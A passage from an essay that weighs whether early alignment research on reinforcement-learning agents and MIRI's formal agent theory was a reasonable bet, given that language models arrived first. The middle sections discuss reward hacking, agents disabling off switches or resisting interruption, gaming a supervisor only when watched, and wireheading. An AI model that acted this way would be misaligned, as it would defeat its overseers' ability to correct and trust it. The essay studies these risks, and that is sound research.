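Dai and Le's 2015 method now looks like an early version of the method used to train GPT, but at the time its results on sorting film reviews and emails were mixed. Language modelling nearly halved the errors on one collection and slightly increased them on another. Dai and Le preferred the autoencoder and suggested that language modelling might be too short-term an objective, because a network can predict the next few words without grasping the whole document. Their claim that unlabelled text is much cheaper than labelled text and can partly replace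 it has held up very well. When they added 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon film reviews to the autoencoder's training, the Rotten Tomatoes error fell to 16.7%.

### 2016 and 2017: AlphaGo, the sentiment neuron and the transformer

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go has far too many positions for a program to search them all, and many specialists had expected such a win to take years longer. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself.

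With hindsight, that sequence resembles the way companies now build language models, and an observer in 2016 might have concluded that learning from human records was the important part. DeepMind's next results suggested the opposite. In October 2017 it announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and beat the earlier versions. In December it announced AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go, learned each from little more than its rules, and defeated the strongest existing programs. DeepMind called it a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. By the end of 2017, anyone following the field had seen that the most famous AI project in the world no longer needed human data.

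People could see the method's limits at the time. The rules of a board game allow perfect simulation, so a program can play millions of games against itself and determine the winner of each one. Few real tasks can be simulated and scored this way. Even in Atari games, agents struggled when rewards were rare. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) worked on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent that mostly tries random moves almost never scores and so has nothing to learn from. They got substantially better results by starting the agent from positions that human players had reached, but needing this help was a sign that the agent couldn't explore by itself. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, success across 57 Atari games came only in 2020.

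OpenAI, founded in December 2015, provides the most interesting evidence because it later built GPT. Its first widely used product, released in April 2016, was Gym, a toolkit for training and comparing reinforcement-learning agents. The technical goals it published that June already included language, but as a skill for an agent to have. Among those goals were a household robot, a single agent that could play many different games, and an agent that could understand language well enough to be useful.

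Some people did think prediction was more important than reward. At a large machine-learning conference in December 2016, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels or rewards was the bulk, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. But his main example of prediction was video, because he wanted machines to learn how the physical world behaves.

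Meanwhile, text prediction was becoming a standard tool. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow found language-model pretraining very effective on every text dataset they tried. They mentioned this almost in passing, in a paper about a different technique.

In April 2017, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported a more surprising result. The researchers, at OpenAI, had trained a network for a month on four graphics processors to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit alone could be used to classify IMDB film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at its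 positive value, the network generated favourable reviews. The training had used no sentiment labels. The network had apparently learned to track sentiment because whether a writer is pleased helps to predict what they will write next.

This was probably the best public hint before 2018 that predicting text could teach a network something about the people who wrote it. OpenAI publicised the result in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which reported that the system could match earlier ones with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples. However, Radford and colleagues were open about their doubts. They ran the experiment partly because it was unclear whether such a low-level task could teach a network high-level concepts. They also hit what they called a "capacity ceiling" on a large set of Yelp reviews, where accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled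 examples grew ten-thousandfold. The final score of 95.2% was slightly below the 95.6% of a simple method that counts short word sequences. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on product reviews to understand picture captions.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" suggested improving the model's design, making the network bigger and training it on a wider mix of text. OpenAI did all three within two years, and the result was GPT-2. The right next step was therefore in print by April 2017, but it was in the section on future work, where many papers make similar suggestions that lead nowhere.

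Two months later, Google researchers introduced the improved design, the transformer, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). It is the network layout behind the GPT models. Earlier networks for text read one word at a time, and each step depended on the previous one, so the hardware could not process a whole passage at once. In a transformer, each position in the text draws directly on every other position available to it, and during training the calculations for all positions run in parallel. On English-to-German translation, the transformer beat the best previous systems by more than two points on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. On English-to-French, it beat the best previous single model with less than a quarter of the training computation.

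"Attention Is All You Need" made claims about translation and training computation, and reported a smaller experiment on sentence structure. Vaswani and colleagues planned to try the design on images, audio and video, and hoped to make text generation less sequential. GPT-2 and GPT-3 still generated text one piece at a time. A reader in 2017 could see that the transformer would reduce the computation needed to train large text models, but would have had to come up on their own with the idea that this mattered for general AI.

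In December 2017 researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported that errors in language modelling fell smoothly and predictably as the training data grew. Critics who think the outcome was foreseeable can also reasonably cite this result, because it gave a reason to expect steady returns from larger models. But the researchers found similar curves for translation, speech and images, so the result supported deep learning in general more than text prediction in particular.

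### 2018: GPT and BERT

By the end of 2018 it was no longer reasonable to treat text prediction as one minor technique among many. In June OpenAI published *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, in which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer, later known as GPT, to predict text from a large collection of books. They then trained it further on labelled examples of each task it would be tested on. OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) reported that it did better than systems designed for the individual task on nine of twelve tests. The tests covered skills such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

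OpenAI described the method as a combination of "two existing ideas" and hoped that others would apply it to larger and more varied collections of text. The announcement was fairly modest, since it made claims only about language tasks and the model still needed labelled examples for each one.

In October 2018 Google released BERT, which outscored GPT on the same kind of test. BERT learned by filling in words hidden in the middle of a passage, using the text on both sides, which left it poorly suited to writing or conversation. Its results strengthened the case for pretraining on text but weakened the case for GPT's version of it. At the end of that year someone could have been confident that pretrained models would take over language processing and still have backed the type that did not lead to today's general systems.

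Meanwhile, OpenAI was using far more computing power for agents than for GPT. Two weeks after announcing GPT, it presented OpenAI Five, a team of agents that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against themselves. OpenAI reported that the Dota project ran on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. GPT had taken about a month on eight graphics processors. Different projects need different amounts of hardware, so the gap doesn't measure OpenAI's confidence in each, but it gives little reason to think the company already knew text prediction would win.

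Others were still asking what all the current methods lacked. Brooks, a well-known roboticist, wrote about the research still needed to reach human-level AI 62 years into the field's history. In the same month that Google released BERT, the Santa Fe Institute held a workshop called "Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning". It was about how people and other natural systems extract meaning from data, according to Mitchell, one of its organisers. Even in May 2019, three months after GPT-2, *AI-GAs* (2019) described most machine-learning research as an implicit search for separate building blocks of intelligence, which someone would later have to fit together. It listed many such blocks, including attention and unsupervised learning, two of the main ingredients of GPT-2.

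### Who expected text prediction to lead to general AI?

A few people came close to predicting which kind of AI would come first. In 1999 the programmer Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence, arguing that a program able to predict text as well as people do would have to be about as intelligent as they are. He spent many years writing compression programs, and Hutter put up prize money for better compression. But both treated compression chiefly as a way to measure intelligence. Hutter's own theory of an ideal general AI, called AIXI, describes a reinforcement learning agent that predicts its observations and chooses actions to earn reward, so it would be odd to cite him in criticizing people who studied agents.

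Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who worked on both the sentiment neuron and GPT, are probably the best candidates for having foreseen that language models would come first. They kept improving text predictors when most of the excitement was about games, which is stronger evidence than a stated opinion. How confident they were is harder to establish. Sutskever said in 2023 that he had believed early on that good compression would lead to learning without labels. His recollection may well be accurate, but it is weak evidence because it came after the outcome was known. The paper he co-wrote in 2017 expressed doubt about the method and called for "further research into language modelling".

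Scientific papers are biased in the other direction, because reviewers dislike grand claims and authors tend to leave them out. So people at OpenAI may have been thinking about general AI even though these papers don't mention it. Advocates of reinforcement learning made grand claims more openly outside their papers. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, told a tutorial audience in 2016 that reinforcement learning plus deep learning equals general intelligence. No equally prominent researcher seems to have publicly made the same claim about text prediction before 2019. Somebody may have made it in an email or an obscure forum post, but an alignment researcher choosing a topic in 2015 could not have learned from it.

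Some people did believe in language models early, but that alone is weak evidence that the outcome was foreseeable. The poll of 2012 and 2013 named 14 specific approaches. If each had 30 public supporters, 30 people would seem to have foreseen the winner, whichever it was, even if all 420 had chosen at random. Testing whether those 30 had insight would require examining their other predictions and comparing their reasons with those of the 390 who were wrong. A prediction also has to be specific enough to count as a success. By 2016 many people thought unsupervised learning would be important, but few, if any, expected a network trained to predict web pages to become the first broadly capable AI.

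### What odds could someone have defended?

The ranges below are a reconstruction from these records. Nobody published them at the time, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably arrive at ranges several points higher or lower. They concern where the first very capable general AI would get most of its abilities. A system that learned mainly by predicting text counts as text prediction even if its developers trained it further with reinforcement learning.

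| Period | Reinforcement learning | Text prediction | Something else, including unknown methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2015 | 15–35% | 2–10% | 60–80% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 30–50% | 3–12% | 40–65% |
| 2018 | 25–50% | 10–25% | 35–60% |

The last column is large because so many experts expected to need new ideas. The poll suggests this, and AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* lists published arguments for that view, many of them about deep learning and reinforcement learning. The column also includes mixtures in which no single method supplied most of the abilities, and learning from video, which LeCun would have ranked above learning from text.

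The rise for reinforcement learning in the second row is mostly due to AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave reinforcement learning agents a 20% chance of coming first, or odds of 1 to 4, and thought these successes were twice as likely if reinforcement learning was the route to general AI as if it was not. The odds would double to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. To get much above 50%, this person would have had to think success at board games was a very good sign of success elsewhere. The trouble agents had with the video game Montezuma's Revenge was a reason to doubt that.

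The same calculation for text prediction might start at about 7% in 2017, or odds of 1 to 13. If GPT and BERT were three times as likely to appear in a world where text prediction would lead to general AI as in one where it would not, they raised the odds to 3 to 13, or about 19%. A much larger factor is hard to justify, because both models would also have been unsurprising if text prediction were very good for language processing but did not lead to general AI.

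Hindsight bias makes the figures for text prediction more likely to be too high than too low. Still, even 2% to 10% is too much to dismiss. Someone who thought carefully about the question in 2015 would not have predicted language models, but would have had no grounds for ruling them out.

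## Was studying reinforcement-learning agents a reasonable bet?

In 2016 and 2017, reinforcement learning was probably the leading known candidate for producing general AI. Alignment researchers also had reason to study it even if it never did, because many of their worries were about systems that pursue goals, and a trained agent was the best working example of one. A researcher could give an agent an off switch and see whether it learned to disable the switch. That experiment would not have been useful on a 2015 language model, which did little more than continue sentences.

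Amodei and colleagues gave three reasons for expecting accidents to become more important: reinforcement learning was improving, agents were moving into more complex environments, and AI systems were gaining autonomy. A speech-recognition program can do only limited harm because a person usually sees its output before acting on it, but a system that controls an industrial process can do damage before anyone has time to correct it.

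Experiments on agents were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training one Atari agent from human judgements cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage.

The last reason was that failures in small agents might predict failures in large ones. Leike and colleagues described their gridworlds as "minimal safety checks" because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a tiny grid is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder. The tests could give a reason to reject a method but not to trust one, since an agent may leave its off switch alone only because it is not capable enough to find it.

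### Christiano's case for "prosaic" alignment

In November 2016, Paul Christiano argued more generally that what he called "prosaic" AGI (artificial general intelligence) should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Such a system would match human behaviour without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers would build it from roughly the methods they already had, with more computing power and more data. He thought the chance of this happening was above 10%.

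One obvious objection is that researchers should wait until they know what the system will look like. Christiano replied that waiting gains them less than it seems to. Suppose alignment would need a completely different solution for each possible design, and the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one. Researchers who work on that design now have a 25% chance that their work applies. If someone told them the right design in advance, the chance would rise to 100%, so knowing would make their work at most four times as valuable. In general the gain is at most

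$$\frac{1}{\text{probability of the most likely design}}$$

and it is smaller if some of the work carries over between designs. The bound is only reassuring if the most likely design has a decent probability. At 2%, knowing could make the work fifty times as valuable, and waiting would look much better.

He also argued that research done early is worth most if powerful AI arrives soon, in which case developers are more likely to have built it from known methods. He added that whatever people eventually build will probably use many of the same techniques, so some of the work should still apply.

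Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align a prosaic system and that the world first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He added that if this one had none, it would be important to establish that, because people would then have to coordinate to avoid building such systems. MIRI was not united against studying machine learning. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* called it plausible that future general AI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the day, and presented a new project based on that possibility.

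Christiano's recommendation depended mainly on his claim that known methods might be enough to build advanced AI. That claim has held up well so far, but it did not favour agents over language models, since both use known methods. Separately, he expected that a superhuman prosaic system would most likely learn by reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to get beyond human performance.

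### How much the research depended on agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau and Armstrong, depended the most of this work on the details of reinforcement learning. They imagined a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, going outside then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. By keeping it dry, the person has unintentionally taught it to avoid the more important job.

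Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in what the agent does, instead of as part of its task. Whether the agent then learns the right thing depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose the agent makes a promising move and a person then forces it to stop. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari agent, values a move by the best action available afterwards, so the forced stop doesn't lower the move's estimated value. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually took next, which was to stop, so the estimate falls and the agent gradually learns to avoid the move.

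They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, provided the agent keeps exploring a finite environment, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also proved a version for an ideal agent that no computer could run, as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown.

Not much of this mathematics carries over to language models. Leike and colleagues noted that policy-gradient methods, the family that developers now mostly use for reinforcement learning on language models, aren't safely interruptible without modification. The proofs also cover only interruptions that override the agent's actions, so they don't apply to the off-switch gridworld, where an interruption traps the agent in a cell and reduces its reward. The definition is more general. A system is safely interruptible if it goes on learning as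 if nobody will interrupt it again, and one could apply that test to other learning systems.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) depended less on any particular algorithm. It described alignment as a game between a person and a robot in which only the person knows what is worth having. Both receive the person's reward, so the robot gains by finding out what the person wants. This differs from copying the person's desires, since a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to help make it rather than to want coffee itself.

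"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proved that simply doing a task well is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot. In one example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 53 cents to the person and a staple 47 cents, but the robot initially knows only that the two values add up to a dollar.

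| Person makes | Worth | Robot infers a paperclip is worth about | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | $1.06 | 75 cents | 90 paperclips | $47.70 | $48.76 |
| One of each | $1.00 | 50 cents | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two paperclips, but with a robot watching, they should give up six cents to show that they hardly care which item they get.

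The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game requires states, actions and a person whose wishes fit into a reward function, but it doesn't specify how the robot learns. Its main practical difficulty was computation, because the early method for solving it had to consider a number of possible actions that grew exponentially with the number of reward functions the person might have. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person acts rationally, but they claimed only that their method could handle "non-trivial problems". The approach would therefore have faced serious obstacles even if reinforcement-learning agents had come first, so the success of language models doesn't explain all its difficulties.

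*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described five problems rather than proposing a single method, and most of them were not specific to agents. The problems were side effects, reward hacking, supervising a system whose work takes a lot of time or effort to check, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training. Only safe exploration is closely tied to learning by trial and error. For reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, Amodei and colleagues gave examples from different kinds of AI. One was an advertising system that displays popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still, and another was a circuit that simulated evolution was meant to design to keep time, but which instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

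The definitions have also had some use outside the laboratory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems, as originally described, to real-world cases, and used the cases to look for difficulties that the descriptions did not adequately address.

The gridworlds were built for reinforcement-learning agents, but they test what a system does, so they work for anything that can choose between up, down, left and right. Leike and colleagues covered eight problems and tested two leading agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden safety measure. The researchers expected this, because neither agent had a mechanism for handling a safety goal missing from its reward. In the test for side effects, for example, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner,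 where nobody can retrieve it, earns 45 visible points but only 35 on the hidden measure, while pushing it aside earns 43 on both, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). That paper also tested language models on five of the gridworlds and turned the problems into office tasks such as migrating a database or handling support tickets.

Low scores on the old tests should be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In the absent-supervisor world, an agent can take a shortcut that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues wanted to catch agents that behave well only when someone is watching, and compared them to diesel cars that detected emissions tests. When Çağatan and Zhao gave the test to four language models, all of them scored far higher on the visible reward than on the hidden measure (GPT-5-mini averaged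 28.1 and 13.4). But the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they behaved consistently even though they failed to avoid the forbidden cell. Since the instructions did not mention a goal or any danger, the models may not have known what the cell meant.

Çağatan and Zhao tested this explanation in another gridworld, a boat race in which an agent can collect points by moving back and forth instead of completing laps. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, but a different model scored 48.4 without that instruction. Ambiguity therefore explained much, but not all, of the first model's failure. The gridworlds are still convenient test cases for language models, but they don't measure quite the same thing as they did for agents.

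### From backflips to summaries

Learning from human preferences is the best test of whether research on agents could be useful for another kind of AI. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Their reward model, the network that predicts people's choices, gives each moment of a clip a score. If the scores in two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

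$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the two clips' scores total 2 and 1, there is a 73% chance that the person picks the first clip. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made, and the agent then learns to earn high scores. The formula isn't specific to robots or games, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ could also be scores for two paragraphs.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to text seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Christiano, Brown and Amodei worked on both projects, and Alec Radford, who had led the work on GPT, joined them for the second.

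| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks, 2017 | 700 per task | Nearly matched agents trained on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 per game | Matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, fell short on others |
| Backflips by a simulated robot, 2017 | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Continuing text in a chosen style, 2019 | 5,000 | Good results |
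| Summarising text, 2019 | 60,000 | Labellers rated the summaries highly, but the model copied whole sentences |

The 2017 results with human judges came from single training runs, so small differences between tasks don't mean much. The failure in the game Q*bert is more informative. The agent never got past the first level, perhaps because people found the short clips confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human judgements worked better than the game's own score with a standard algorithm, because people gave the agent credit for getting closer to the cars ahead before it could pass any. The method's success seems to depend largely on whether people can tell which of two outputs is better.

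In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their labellers judged summaries by simple rules of thumb, and that the model had learned to exploit those rules. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a learned reward would be open to this sort of gaming. So when learning rewards from human feedback was extended from reinforcement-learning agents to text, one of its weaknesses carried over along with its strengths.

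The transfer to language models does not look like luck. The method requires a system whose outputs people can compare and that can be trained towards higher scores. Language models meet both conditions, and a reader in 2017 could have seen that many other possible systems would too. The 2017 paper cited earlier work that used human preferences outside reinforcement learning. Its contribution was to make the approach practical for large neural networks by reducing the feedback needed, with people judging less than 1% of what the agent did.

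Later work also suggests that reinforcement learning was less essential than people's comparisons, at least for some tasks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on such comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method matched or outperformed the older one at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single requests.

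A researcher could have allowed for uncertainty about which kind of system would come first. Suppose someone in 2017 gave agents a 40% chance, text prediction 8%, and everything else 52%. A method that works only on agents would have had a 40% chance of being relevant. Learning from preferences requires a trainable system with outputs that people can compare. If that covered agents, text prediction, and half of everything else, the method would have had a 74% chance. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap between them is a reason to prefer methods that require little of the system, and researchers could have recognized it before anyone knew about GPT-3.

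There was some luck as well. An untrained Atari agent starts with nearly random moves, while GPT-2 could already write fluent sentences, so people could compare sensible outputs from the start. OpenAI also happened to employ both the people who developed the method and the people who built GPT. These circumstances probably sped up the transfer, but the method would have been suitable without them.

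Whether the transfer did much good is a separate dispute. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's later defence of this work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one comment argues that other people at OpenAI would have done the same or something equally good anyway. Another credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guesses that ChatGPT sped up AI development about as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. The two comments are hard to reconcile, since work that others would soon have done anyway can't have sped things up very much. Neither gives a reason to think that studying agents in 2017 was a poor way to find a method that would carry over.

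### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The most serious criticism of this research, which doesn't depend on language models, is that safety writers treated reinforcement learning as a process that produces agents which want reward, even though the algorithms of the time already gave reason to think otherwise. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has made this criticism, partly against *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently sophisticated reinforcement-learning agent would be likely to seize control of its own reward signal, known as wireheading.

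To see the problem, consider REINFORCE, an algorithm published in 1992. After an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $r$, the algorithm changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network chooses that action, and the last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. $\alpha$ scales each step, and $b$ is a typical reward for comparison. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 3, a reward of 5 moves the parameters 0.2 units along that direction, and a reward of 1 moves them 0.2 units the other way.

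Reward enters this equation only as a multiplier. It strengthens or weakens whatever the agent has just done, and the agent may have no representation of reward at all. If the office-cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* never disables its vision in training, the algorithm never strengthens that behaviour. The robot may learn habits that lead to clean rooms, or to something that accompanied clean rooms in training, without pursuing its reward signal.

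This is a process criticism, since anyone with a textbook could have made it in 2014. It also counts against some of the works discussed here. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an agent which finds an easy way to hack its reward "won't be inclined to stop", and that an agent whose reward depends on a person may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE.

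One reasonable reply is that the most celebrated systems of the period, DeepMind's Atari agent and AlphaGo, differed from REINFORCE because both had a component that looked for actions with a high estimated value. Bostrom described agents that learn such estimates, but added that an agent would need a good enough model of the world to think of wireheading. Such an agent could work out that tampering would increase its reward without trying it first. Many people expected advanced AI to plan this way.

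Defenders also say that researchers did understand the equation. One who worked at Berkeley from 2017 remembers hearing people describe policy gradients in these terms since 2016. This recollection dates from after the dispute began, so it isn't strong evidence, but it would be surprising if people who had implemented these algorithms didn't know how they worked. The critics' better point is that someone can know an equation and still not apply it when reasoning about future AI. People can easily slide from "training selected this agent for getting reward" to "this agent is trying to get reward", and then to "this agent will find the best possible way to get reward". Each step needs its own argument, which safety writers often didn't provide.

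Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere studied perfectly optimal agents because they thought such agents were easier to reason about and might resemble very powerful future systems more closely than the weak agents of the day did. Those are fair reasons to study optimal agents, but they don't show that training will produce one.

The mistake affects the five works to different degrees. Learning from human preferences relies on training to make high-scoring behaviour more common, and it works the same way whether or not the agent wants a high score. The gridworlds measure behaviour, not motives. The game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a robot that maximises the person's reward, so someone would still have to explain how to train one. *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes the agent's goal as maximising reward but shows that two algorithms with this goal respond differently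 to interruptions. The critics say this kind of attention to algorithms was missing.

Much of the worry about badly chosen rewards also still applies. Amodei and colleagues imagined rewarding a cleaning robot for the amount of bleach it uses, because cleaner offices tend to use more. If the robot ever pours bleach down the drain in training, it will get a high reward and learn to pour away bleach more often, even if it has no concept of reward. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem in Pong when they collected all their human judgements at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept up the same rally forever. The worry about wireheading is more doubtful, because the agent usually has to either stumble on a way to tamper with its reward or plan to do so.

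### Was it a good choice of topic?

Studying reinforcement-learning agents was a reasonable bet. Agents were more likely to come first than any other named approach, they let researchers run experiments on goal-directed behaviour with few resources, and several of the problems and methods didn't depend on agents coming first. A critic could still say that too many people made the same choice, but each of them could have chosen sensibly even if the field as a whole divided its effort badly.

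The assumptions were only partly reasonable. It was sensible to expect small agents to reveal some of the faults of large ones, as long as nobody took a good score as proof of safety. It was also sensible to worry about reward-seeking in agents that plan ahead. But it was a mistake to talk as if all reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Researchers who did so should have known better from an equation that was already 24 years old in 2016. It would have been a mistake even if agents had come first.

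## Was formal agent theory a reasonable bet?

Researchers at MIRI had a harder case to make than people who studied reinforcement-learning agents, because no existing AI system worked the way their theories described. The largest part of the agenda that Soares and Fallenstein set out in 2014 was highly reliable agent design. They asked how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, choose between actions, and reason about facts it hasn't had time to work out, and how it could trust a more intelligent successor. They also wanted to design systems that let people correct them, and to find ways of teaching a system what people value.

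Most of the papers that outside reviewers later criticised were about reasoning with too little time, which MIRI calls logical uncertainty. MIRI also had its clearest success on this problem, so it is the best one to examine.

### Putting odds on the digits of π

Consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated that digit should presumably give the claim a probability of about 10%. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explained in *Logical Induction* (2016), ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. One of its rules is that a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it:

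$$\text{if } A \Rightarrow B, \text{ then } P(A) \le P(B)$$

In standard logic, "A implies B" holds whenever B is true, whatever A is about. So if the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the reasoner must be equally sure of that. The theory therefore allows only a probability of 100% or 0%, and the reasoner can't tell which is right without doing the calculation.

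One repair is to apply the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. But then the reasoner can assign any probability before the proof, including 99%. MIRI's researchers wanted the earlier probabilities to respect known logical relationships. If a program can't output both 0 and 1, the probabilities of those outputs shouldn't add up to more than 100%, even before anyone has run it. They also wanted the probabilities to follow observed frequencies, so that each possible value of a distant digit of π gets about 10%. Soares recalled in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI had a method for each of these, but that the simple versions didn't work together.

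Garrabrant and colleagues combined them by treating probabilities as prices. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. When the reasoner gives a claim a probability of 30%, imaginary traders can buy or sell its share for 30 cents, and they look for mistakes in the prices. Roughly, a reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with limited computing time and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from it.

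Suppose the reasoner prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large *n*, where a share pays $1 if the claim is true. A trader can sell one share for each digit, keeping enough in reserve to survive a run of sevens. After 1,000 digits it has collected $300 and paid out about $100. The profit keeps growing, so a reasoner that keeps this price isn't a logical inductor. If the price were 5 cents, the trader would buy instead. The price has to settle near 10 cents unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, in which case some trader will use it and the prices will have to follow.

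Traders can also profit when the reasoner's prices are logically inconsistent. If shares in "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" cost 70 cents each, a trader can sell one of each for $1.40. At most one will pay out its $1, so the trader gains at least 40 cents. The reasoner can make this mistake a few times, but not for an endless series of programs.

The algorithm finds suitable prices by running the traders itself. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives a compact version of the method, which it calls the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. On day *t*, the algorithm takes the first *t* trading strategies on a list and ignores any whose orders could leave it in debt. It then adds up the remaining orders and looks for prices at which total demand is close to zero. At those prices, the traders as a group can win almost nothing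 from the reasoner.

"Logical Induction" builds on an old argument for probability theory, that a rational person's odds should never let someone else place bets that are certain to win. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened this requirement by considering only opponents who can compute their bets in a reasonable time. They proved that if a reasoner meets this weaker requirement, its beliefs become consistent in the limit, it often spots patterns in mathematics long before it can prove them, and it learns to trust its future beliefs without running into paradoxes of self-reference.

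This was real progress on a problem that philosophers and mathematicians had discussed since at least 1950, but Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so they don't ensure a sensible answer on any particular day. A reasoner would still count as a logical inductor if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense.

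### Why study reasoning that no computer will do?

In *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 MIRI essay, Nate Soares claimed that solving problems like this one would help people design safer AI whatever its architecture. To find such problems, he asked what researchers still couldn't do if the task were far easier.

His example was a computer the size of Jupiter with the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, many problems become simple. For example, if the goal were instead to get a high score on a display on an indestructible box, the computer could go through every possible theory of how the box works, discard those that didn't fit its observations, and choose the actions that the remaining theories predict will score highest. It could do this without understanding the theories, because it would only need their predicted scores.

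The world doesn't provide a score for how much diamond it contains, so the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and check which were bonded to four others. It would also have to keep track of diamond after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write this program, even for a computer with unlimited computing power. Using a diamond detector to supply the score wouldn't solve the problem, because the highest-scoring plan might be to tamper with the detector.

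Soares concluded that some of the basic theory was missing and that people could develop it decades before they needed it. He pointed to Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before modern computers existed, and to Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability theory on firm foundations. People remember these cases because the theories turned out to be useful, so they are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. A fair sample would also include theories that nobody ever applied.

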